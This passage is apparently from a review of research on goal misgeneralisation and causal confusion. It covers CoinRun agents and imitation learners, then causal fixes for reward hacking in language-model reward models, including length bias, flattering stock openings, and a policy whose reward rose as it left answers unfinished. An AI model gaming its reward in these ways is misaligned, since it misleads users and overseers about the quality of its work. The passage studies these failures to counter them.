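| Unlock | 63.8 | 64.2 | 18.3 | 61.4 |
| Crash | 69.8 | 91.5 | 52.6 | 84.3 |

The comparison is cleanest in Unlock, where the two versions earned almost the same reward while the correlation held, but only GRADER kept most of its reward afterwards. Graphs between these two extremes gave intermediate rewards, which were higher for more accurate graphs. This is strong evidence that unnecessary causal links can make an agent fragile.

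GRADER also shows a limit to learning from random behaviour. Data from early training may help an agent distinguish variables, but an agent acting at random rarely reaches the door with the key in hand. A version of GRADER that learned its graph only from random data scored 13.9 in Unlock after the change. The full method did better because its policy and graph improved together, and a more competent policy reached situations that revealed more of the graph.

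The benefit of causal knowledge depends on how the agent uses it, as with the actor and critic in CoinRun. ICIN, another method in the comparison, received the true graph and learned a policy by imitating an expert, yet scored only 32.7 in Unlock and 15.8 in Crash once the correlations had gone.

These tests could not show an agent learning the wrong goal from its reward, because Ding and colleagues gave the planner each goal as an input, along with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent only had to learn how its actions change the world. A low score therefore indicates poor predictions or poor planning. The gains reflect better prediction or planning, which Ngo and colleagues expect causal knowledge to improve even when the goal is wrong.

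### Making up the missing cases

If training contains too few cases that separate correlated variables, an agent might generate its own. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has encountered heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other, but a car that has learned to link them may fail on a busy road at night.

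Their method alters one variable at a time in the recorded data. If it picks brightness in a daytime record, it looks for another record with a very different brightness but similar values for everything else. It then copies that brightness into the first record, which now describes heavy traffic at night. More exactly, to replace variable i of state s_t, it chooses the record k that maximises

$$\frac{(s_t^i-s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s_t^j-s_k^j)^2}.$$

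A learned model with a sparse causal graph predicts the next state and reward that would follow from the altered state. The agent trains on a mix of real and altered records.

The researchers tested eight driving and robot tasks, scaling the scores so that an ordinary agent got 1 under training conditions. After the correlations changed, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and an agent trained with their method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. Training on states with random noise, a common way to make agents robust, sometimes led to lower scores than ordinary training. Random noise adds small variations around familiar states, but heavy traffic at night is very different from anything in the training data.

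They also tested whether a preference for few variables would have been enough, by penalising the first-layer weights of an ordinary agent. The penalty helped when one of the correlated variables was irrelevant to the task, as brightness was, but not when both mattered, as in a task where the positions of a door and its handle were correlated in training. An agent cannot solve that problem by ignoring one of the variables. CoinRun is similar because the agent needs to detect both coins and walls.

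On the original CoinRun levels, the method could combine a coin at position 3 with a wall at position 10. But the reward for that invented level would come from a model trained only on levels where the coin and the wall were together. If the model had learned that the wall brings reward, training on the invented level would reinforce the mistake. The method may have worked in driving because traffic varies in many other ways, which could let the model learn how cars behave.

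Some swaps also break real causal links and produce impossible states. When altered records made up more than 80 per cent of the data, the agent did badly both before and after the change. Ding and colleagues also supplied a short list of variables and did not test the method on images. They measured reward, so their results also don't show whether the failing agents pursued other goals competently or simply performed badly.

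### Back to CoinRun

An ordinary CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of this in the internal state of PPO agents. That makes sense if the network keeps only what helps it earn reward, because an agent can finish every training level by running right and avoiding danger. It is also a reason to train an encoder to reconstruct the screen, since the encoder would then have to record the coin even if the policy ignored it.

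*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies causal representation learning to CoinRun. Its agent, CSR, learns hidden variables from images by predicting the screen and the reward. It also learns which variables affect the screen, the reward and each other, with a penalty that removes unnecessary links. When it meets new levels, it first adjusts a few numbers that describe what has changed. If its predictions are still poor, it adds new variables, an average of 6.8 in CoinRun.

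CSR adapted better than the methods the researchers compared it with, but they had changed the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin. The agent trained on 500 easier levels, then continued training on harder ones with new enemies. This tests whether an agent can extend its skills, and they again measured reward. If the coin and the wall were always together, CSR's penalty on links would not favour the coin over the wall. The policy would probably receive both anyway, because CSR keeps any variable that affects the screen.

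*CoinRun* (2023) directly addresses goal misgeneralisation in the game, using a different technique called concept extrapolation. Its agent, ACE, trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal. However, the coin and the wall were together whenever ACE received reward, so something other than the reward must have led it to choose the coin over the wall, such as a built-in preference or a person's choice between possible goals.

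None of these agents learned a causal encoding in levels where the coin was always by the wall and then faced levels where it was elsewhere. The experiments date from 2021 to 2024, so they do not show how newer methods would perform. A convincing test would need to measure how often the agent competently ran past the coin, as well as how much reward it lost. It would also need to include ordinary agents trained on the same levels, because they can sometimes learn to pursue the coin even when its position varies only a little. When Shah and colleagues placed coins at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level, an ordinary agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

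## Using interventions and queries to tell the goal from the proxy

An agent that learns only from the levels it happens to meet may train for a long time before it reaches one where the coin is away from the wall. If its encoding represents the coin and the wall separately, someone could instead look for a situation where the two are apart and find out what the agent should do there. This proposal combines the optimists' position with that of the advocates of better data, because the separate variables provide candidate goals and a well-chosen test is used to choose between them.

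### Sixteen candidates and four answers

Suppose there are k candidate variables, each representing a possible goal, and exactly one is right. A test is a situation in which some candidates call for one action and the rest for another, together with an answer about which action is correct. If every test halves the remaining candidates, about log₂ k tests are enough to identify the goal. Four well-chosen levels could therefore single out the coin from 16 features that always shared a position in training, while checking the features one at a time could take 15 tests. A thousand candidates would need about ten tests if each one halved the field.

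The list grows quickly if the goal might depend on several variables at once. Each of n variables may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. With 30 variables, that is more than a billion sets. Thirty yes-or-no answers would still be enough to find the right set if each answer halved the list, but it is difficult to find tests that split such a long list evenly.

### The brake light

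The main proposal of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a search over sets of causes. The paper's agents learn by copying an expert's recorded actions, without any reward. In its illustration, two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

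De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five simulated tasks by showing the learner the expert's previous action. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver better but had nearly twice as many collisions.

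The researchers could not identify the right causes from statistics on the recordings. In MountainCar, a task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, they measured how much information each variable added about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant variable added 0.027. The real causes are the car's present position and speed, which add almost nothing because they follow exactly from the previous state and action, even though the expert acts on them. The researchers therefore turned to interventions.

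### One network for every set of causes

Their method has three steps:

1. Describe each candidate by a list G of n zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the expert's action depends on that variable.
2. Train a single network on all the lists. For each training example, the program draws G at random, sets the excluded variables to zero and gives the network both the result and G itself.
3. Use tests to choose a list, and keep the policy that goes with it.

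If X is the list of variables and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, the policy for G is

$$\pi_G(X)=f(X\odot G,\;G).$$

One network f thus contains 2ⁿ policies, including one that brakes for pedestrians and one that brakes for the light. The chosen policy can use only the variables on its list, so choosing the causes also changes the behaviour, which answers part of the sceptics' objection.

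The tests can take two forms, the first of which is expert queries. The program collects situations by running a mixture of the policies, then asks the expert what to do in the ones where the policies disagree most. For the car, a useful situation would be a pedestrian ahead while the brake light is off. The program then gives more probability to lists whose policies match the expert's answers.

The alternative is trial in the environment. The program runs one policy for a whole episode, records the total reward, and repeats this with other lists. It then fits a weight wᵢ to each variable, which measures how much including that variable raises the reward, and tries lists with probability

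$$p(G)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_iG_i\Big).$$

The program estimates only n weights instead of 2ⁿ scores. This shortcut treats each variable's contribution as separate, so it could mislead when two variables help only in combination.

### What the answers cost

Through trial in the environment, the learner found the correct causes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. It needed only tens of episodes, while GAIL, a rival method that learns by making its behaviour in the environment resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 to do as well in Hopper.

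Expert queries closed only part of the gap, but few were needed. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner has reached, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In three Atari games, expert queries were ineffective, though trials in the environment helped in all three. De Haan and colleagues believe the queries were ineffective because agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

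The method starts from disentangled variables. To test whether this matters, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three variables so that each input mixed causes with the irrelevant variable. With 30 trial episodes, the average return was −137 using the original variables and −145 using the rotated ones. With 20 expert queries, it was −140 and −165 respectively. For the Atari games, they had to learn the variables from images, using an autoencoder that encourages the learned variables to be independent. Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to this kind of encoder, so it was not guaranteed to separate the variables.

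In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a later algorithm that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. Instead, it relies on developers choosing the state in which an episode starts, which they can usually do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never masks a variable that influences the expert, although it may fail to mask some that don't. Like the earlier work, it assumes a disentangled representation.

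These studies concern the causes of an expert's actions, and their approach is harder to apply to goals. The learner's own driving breaks the link between braking and the light, because the light stays off until the learner brakes. But running through a CoinRun level does not move the coin away from the wall, so the trials would have to use levels where the coin is already elsewhere.

### Paying an agent to find its own mistakes

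An agent could look for such situations itself if it earned reward for finding them. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon tried this in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020), using a grid world where an agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so its causal model tends to link keys to better health. The display also sometimes shows food where there is none, which makes food, the true cause, a less reliable predictor of health than food and a key together.

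Their program learns a causal model from random play, then trains the agent on a special reward for producing data that might refute the model. It adds the new data, learns the model again and repeats the cycle. The researchers compared three such rewards:

- *Loss* pays the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.
- *Edge* picks a supposed link, such as the one from keys to health, and pays the agent for making the cause high and the effect low.
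- *Node* pays the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.

To break the false link, the agent has to spend its key on a chest and then eat without one. In the two misleading layouts, random play and play for the ordinary reward very rarely led to the correct graph, while data from the special rewards led to it more often. Loss did best in the smaller of these layouts because Edge and Node work only if the program first picks the right link or variable. Edge and Node also stopped finding good policies as the environment became more complex. The search took many episodes for such a simple world, with 8,000 in the smaller layout and 50,000 in the larger one.

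Volodin and colleagues supplied the features by hand, including useful combinations of them, and judged success by the learned causal graph instead of the agent's behaviour. They showed that an agent can correct its causal model, but did not test whether it would then pursue a different goal.

### Finding the rare cases in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot run new experiments, but it can train more often on the most informative recordings. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained several value networks on the same data and measured how much the networks disagreed about an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action in that state. Their program then chose examples with probability proportional to this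 disagreement. Another version favoured examples where the networks' predictions had large errors.

One of their tests used the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse had learned to run to the corner. The recordings contained 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place, so only about 3 per cent could be used to tell the goal from its usual position. Active sampling matched the best performance of uniform sampling in half as many training steps. The lower-scoring uniformly trained agents could still reach the corner of hard mazes, so this is direct evidence about goal misgeneralisation. But both kinds of agent ended with similar rewards, so active sampling mainly made training faster.

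In a traffic task, a flashing tile showed when the vehicle ahead had stopped, and an agent that obeyed the tile instead of the traffic light would act correctly in 98 per cent of the data. With uniform sampling, the agent needed four times as many training steps as it did without the tile, and active sampling removed most of this delay. In Enduro, a racing game with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling raised the best reward by about 40 per cent. The researchers tried 20 Atari games and chose Enduro because it was one of the few that consistently showed this kind of confusion, so the gain may not be typical.

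Active sampling can only emphasise cases that distinguish the goal from the proxy if they are already in the data. The original CoinRun levels contain no such cases, so all the networks might learn the wall as the goal.

### Asking which behaviour is better

The answers can also come from human comparisons, the usual training data for reward models. Tien and colleagues found that 52,326 comparisons were not enough to separate causes from correlates, and suggested active queries as a way to do so. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks to test this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Most recorded agents walk to the goal and stop, so still water predicts success, although an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

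The IMPEC method keeps a ranked chain of recorded behaviours. It selects the recording whose place in the chain would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then finds that place by comparing the recording with a few others. Ideally, placing a recording in a chain of 30 takes about five comparisons, because each one halves the possible places. The recording's place then shows how it compares with every other one in the chain.

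IMPEC and ordinary preference learning each had 300 comparisons in the simpler tasks and 600 in the two harder ones (Lava with a moved goal, and Go to a door). The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and measured the policy's true return over five runs. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such an improvement.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
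|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moved goal | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better on average, but with only five runs per task the evidence is modest. In a larger comparison, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 ordinary ones, and that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.082). Ordinary learning became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used. Well-chosen questions therefore seem to reduce the number of answers needed, but by far less than in the ideal case, where 30 answers are enough to pick out one of a billion candidates.

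### A language model as the judge

Human answers are expensive, so Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo instead. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese placed in a region in the upper right corner of a maze. After two-thirds of the training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the mouse's paths and asked how the mouse's behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, the answer included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

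The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and had the language model compare pairs of its paths. They trained a reward model on 1,800 pairs and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes. For seven of the ten region sizes, the mouse generalised better than one trained on the true reward throughout, and for the other three it did about equally well. There was no gain when the cheese was always in the same square. The reward model had learned from mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner, but in that case the mouse never trained in one, so the reward model could not correct its behaviour.

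The language model was better at judging paths than producing them. It solved only 10 per cent of mazes, but correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because half the paths in that test reached it. The language model could use the intended goal only because the researchers stated in its prompt that the mouse should reach the cheese. The mouse's training had left that goal ambiguous.

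### Keeping two goals in play

Ordinary training produces one policy, but *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes keeping several. Its network has shared features and several output heads. Each head learns to fit the labelled training data while giving different answers from the other heads on unlabelled data from the new setting. A few labels for the most informative examples then show which head to use. The method can apply even when a spurious feature predicts every training label, because the heads need not all rely on that feature.

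Stuart Armstrong and colleagues apply a similar idea to the game CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent, ACE, explored 50 unrewarded levels with displaced coins and formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training: getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person could then pick the right hypothesis by comparing one typical image for each, and this single bit of information led ACE to favour the coin. ACE then trained on the chosen hypothesis for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins.

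The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE, which pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE after one human answer | 71.70% |

The prudent agent did not need an answer because it could often satisfy both hypotheses by visiting both the coin and the wall. This would not work if the two goals conflicted. Even ACE missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the challenge is too strong, although the agent may have died on the way to the coin in some of those levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it found exactly these two hypotheses, which is the hardest part of the problem.

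No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined a learned causal encoding with queries used to choose among an agent's possible goals. The closest recent work is by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who select levels automatically. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy, instead of assuming a correct reward, and still encourage safe behaviour there.

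### Why four answers may not be enough

The count assumes that the true goal is on the list. Four yes-or-no answers can come in 16 different sequences, and with perfect halving each sequence leaves one of the 16 candidates. So if the true goal is missing, the answers will still leave one candidate, with no sign of a mistake. An extra test can reveal the mistake only if that candidate and the true goal call for different actions in the test.

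In CoinRun, the true goal could realistically be missing from the list of candidate variables. Trinh and colleagues let an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but when the request depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. That state did not seem to represent the coin, so a displaced coin probably did not trigger a request. A list can also include the right variable but omit the right function of it, such as closeness to the mouth, which Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed to learn.

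Wrong answers are another problem, because halving works only if every answer is right. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, all four are right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of the time. At the 77 per cent accuracy of the language model in the maze, the figure is about 35 per cent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the 66 per cent to 89, but this requires 12 answers and works only if the errors are independent. Repetition would not have helped the supervisors who mistook the claw's position for a grasp. In IMPEC, one wrong answer can also lead to many wrong inferences. If it puts the best recording in the lower half of a chain of 30, the program will infer that the recording is worse than about 15 others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IMPEC is sensitive to wrong answers, and they kept the noise in their experiments low.

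Some variables cannot be changed separately. If the 16 candidates form eight pairs that always change together, three answers can narrow them to one pair, but a fourth test cannot separate the two that remain. For cases where every available level keeps the goal and the proxy together, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention asking for help as one option.

The most informative test may be too dangerous to run. De Haan and colleagues note that one may not be able to put a human driver into the hazardous situations a learner might reach, and they propose trying policies in the environment instead. On a real road, that would mean letting wrong policies drive, including the one that waits for the brake light before braking. Volodin's Edge reward has a similar flaw. To test whether keys improve health, it would reward the agent for holding keys while its health is low, in a game that ends when health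 reaches zero. Recorded data and pairs of images avoid these dangers, but recordings may not contain the decisive case, and images can mislead the person judging them.

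## Causal methods for the reward models of language models

A reward model trained on human judgements of a language model's answers can treat a correlate of quality as its cause. The usual correlates are an answer's length, formatting and agreement with the user. When a language model exploits this error, researchers call it reward hacking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) links reward hacking to the causal confusion that de Haan's and Tien's teams studied in simpler agents.

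### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where y_w is the answer they preferred and y_l is the other one. The developers then adjust the language model's policy π to maximise

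$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. PPO can optimise this objective directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on pairs of answers, which a reward model can rank. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training.

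Optimisation can turn a small error in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^{r/β} and rescales the results. Suppose the reward model gives an extra 0.5 to answers that open with a certain phrase, which the original model used 1 per cent of the time. If two answers were otherwise equally good, this would raise the predicted chance of preferring the one with the phrase from 50 to only 62 per cent. But with β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the phrase by e⁵ ≈ 148, so it would open about 60 per cent of answers.

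### Answers borrowed from other prompts

A reward model can do well without using the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80 per cent of preferred answers are the longer ones, a model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting words. In their causal graph, the prompt and the two answers determine a signal S, which measures how much better one answer serves the prompt. The answers alone determine an artefact A, such as a difference in length or in the use of bold type. S affects the human preference C, but Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't always establish whether A does too. If S and A are perfectly correlated, the data are consistent with any division of credit between them, just as the original CoinRun levels are consistent with any division between the coin and the wall.

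Their remedy, RRM (robust reward model), adds comparisons that use answers to other prompts. Each original comparison yields 14 new ones. In eight, an answer to the prompt beats an answer to another prompt. The other six pair two answers to other prompts and count as ties. Suppose 60 per cent of preferred answers and 40 per cent of rejected ones contain bold type. In the eight new pairs with a winner, originally preferred and originally rejected answers are equally common among the winners and among the losers, so bold type appears in 50 per cent of each group.

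However, a reward model could satisfy all 14 new comparisons with the rule "prefer the answer that is on topic, and if both are, prefer the longer one". None of the new pairs compares a short, good answer with a long, bad one to the same prompt. The pairs discourage a general preference for length, but they can't rule out a preference for length that applies only when both answers are relevant. RRM also can't treat agreement with the user as an artefact, because whether an answer agrees depends on what the user wrote. It could at most remove a preference for stock phrases of agreement.

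Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 comparisons and added new ones that an ordinary reward model had misjudged, for a total of 2.4 million. They based their reward model on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They then used it to train policies with DPO. AlpacaEval-2 compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, with or without a correction for length, and MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10. ODIN, an earlier method, explicitly separates length from quality.

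| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | Not reported | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 84.15% | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

The policy improved, but most of the gain seems to come from shorter answers, since the win rate before correction for length rose by only two points. RRM's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.58 to 90.62 per cent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by another team, also found the borrowed answers effective.

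RRM does not need a list of artefacts, but its network does not learn separate variables for S and A either. It relies on rules for labelling the new pairs, so it is causal reasoning about data rather than causal representation learning. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the signal instead of weakening the artefact. It measures how well an answer matches the intention behind the prompt and uses this score to help train the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.6 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter model.

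### Rewriting one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, supply comparisons between relevant answers that RRM lacks. In their causal graph, an answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

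1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the causal attributes that matter for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the new comparison.
3. The program pairs the original and rewritten answers with an unrelated question and labels each such pair a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

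If Δ is the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair, the reward model minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The second sum is smallest when tied answers get the same score. Suppose that making an answer clearer also makes it longer. Training on the rewritten pair would then lead the reward model to give higher scores for both clarity and length. But when the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, so they are tied and the longer one should not score higher.

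Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on the same preference data. The table gives RewardBench accuracies for models based on Gemma-2-9B that judge both answers together.

| Reward model | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| Crome | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |

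RRM's gain over ordinary training was smaller here than in its own paper, 1.3 points instead of 3.5, though the training data differed. In some other versions of the experiment, Crome did slightly worse than RRM on difficult chat. On reWordBench, which paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text, Crome did better than RRM in 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.78 per cent between the two benchmarks, nearly as much as RRM's 21.54 per cent, so much of its advantage comes from being more accurate to begin with.

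Crome's effect on behaviour is less certain because Srivastava and colleagues measured it mainly by best-of-N selection. When Crome and RRM each chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45 per cent of cases and RRM's in 22 per cent, and the rest were ties. The answers Crome chose also complied with harmful requests less often. Selecting from 32 ordinary answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning, which can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

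The variables in Crome come from another language model, so the reward model does not discover them. Some of the gain may come from the other model's knowledge of what makes a good answer. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters, but Gemma was still three times the size of the reward model it helped train.

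They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. This resembles the optimists' claim that separating variables reduces the amount of data needed. However, the theorem assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The example of clarity and length violates the second assumption.

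### Penalising a listed feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of spurious features. In its graph, a feature Z, such as length, affects the text of the answer. The text determines the true reward, which affects the human label. Z also affects the label directly, because people may favour long or flattering answers whatever their quality.

If judges would choose differently when only the length of a response changed, length is a direct cause of their labels. A method that found every direct cause of human preference would therefore keep length, just as Cohen's agent would correctly learn that its reward depends on the camera image. Wang and colleagues can remove length only because the designers have decided that it should not count.

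Ideally, the reward would stay the same if Z changed and everything else about the answer that does not depend on Z stayed fixed. Checking this requires pairs of answers that are hard to produce, so Wang and colleagues instead penalise statistical dependence between the reward and Z. They sort answers into bins by length, for example, and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

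P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

The penalty comes in two versions. The unconditional version compares all answers, while the conditional one compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other. The choice matters when the feature is correlated with quality. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" had an 80 per cent chance of opening the preferred answer and a 20 per cent chance of opening the rejected one. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to preferred answers and 0 to rejected ones would give an average of 0.8 to answers with the phrase and 0.2 to the rest. The unconditional version would penalise this difference, even though the scores are correct. The conditional version would not, because preferred answers all score 1 and rejected answers all score 0, with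 or without the phrase.

The results fit this reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64 per cent and the conditional one to 19.78 per cent. The penalties therefore changed behaviour after optimisation, but in a narrow sense. In the prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so the policy was not endorsing falsehoods. The experiment measured a verbal habit more than a willingness to flatter.

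On film reviews where training had linked a topic such as music to positive opinions, the conditional version of the penalty reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 73.9 to 57.6 per cent. The unconditional version raised it to 88.0 per cent. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional version was usually more accurate. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, both versions reduced the average measured bias, with little effect on the general quality of answers. Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reward models and, for length bias, with a simple length penalty, but not with RRM or ODIN.

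### Learning the split

Only one of these methods learns its variables. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, include several of the researchers behind CSR, the CoinRun agent that learned hidden variables from images. Their reward model, CausalRM, turns a language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer into two lists of numbers. The 128 numbers in z_c are supposed to hold the causes of reward, and the 512 in z_n everything else. The reward depends on z_c alone. Training minimises

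$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}_c+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rec}}+\lambda_3\mathrm{KL}_n-\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each list can hold, and L_rec ensures that the lists together can reconstruct the original summary. L_adv is the error of an adversary, a small network trained to predict preferences from z_n. The encoder is trained to increase this error, which should remove from z_n anything useful for predicting reward.

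This objective does not distinguish a cause of preference from a correlate. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps to predict preferences, so the adversary pushes information about length out of z_n. Reconstruction still requires that information, so it goes into z_c, where the reward can use it. Yang and colleagues prove that the right variables are identifiable under certain conditions, including one about invariance, but acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone is still an open problem in general.

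CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. On correct answers to maths problems, the standard deviation of its average score across lengths was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for Wang's penalty, both of which had length as a labelled feature. Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's figure to 0.13, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about z_c. The objective alone therefore does not explain why the method works.

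In another test, the researchers added a stock opening to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data, but to both equally often in the test data. On familiar kinds of dialogue, the ordinary reward model was 59.2 per cent accurate, ODIN 66.7, Wang's penalty 67.1 and CausalRM 70.6, even though CausalRM had no label for the opening. This gives Wang's method some independent support, though only for ranking answers. If the researchers chose which preferred and rejected answers to alter independently, about 4 per cent of training pairs had the opening on the rejected answer alone. As in the experiment with coloured poles, the learner therefore had some examples in which the misleading cue and the correct choice differed.

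### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Tien and colleagues found that policies can fail even when their reward models are accurate, and this also happens in language models. Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on four reward models and tested the policies on five sets of maths problems outside the training data. Two earlier methods are GoalRM, which learns to tell good answers from bad by the goal they lead to, and InfoRM, which compresses the summary into a single list.

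| Reward model | Accuracy in ranking two answers | Policy's accuracy on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models ranked answers about equally well, but the policies trained on them differed by almost 40 points. InfoRM's policy started leaving its solutions unfinished, without the final answer in the required format, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. A benchmark of ready-made answers would not reveal this, because few of those answers would be unfinished in this way.

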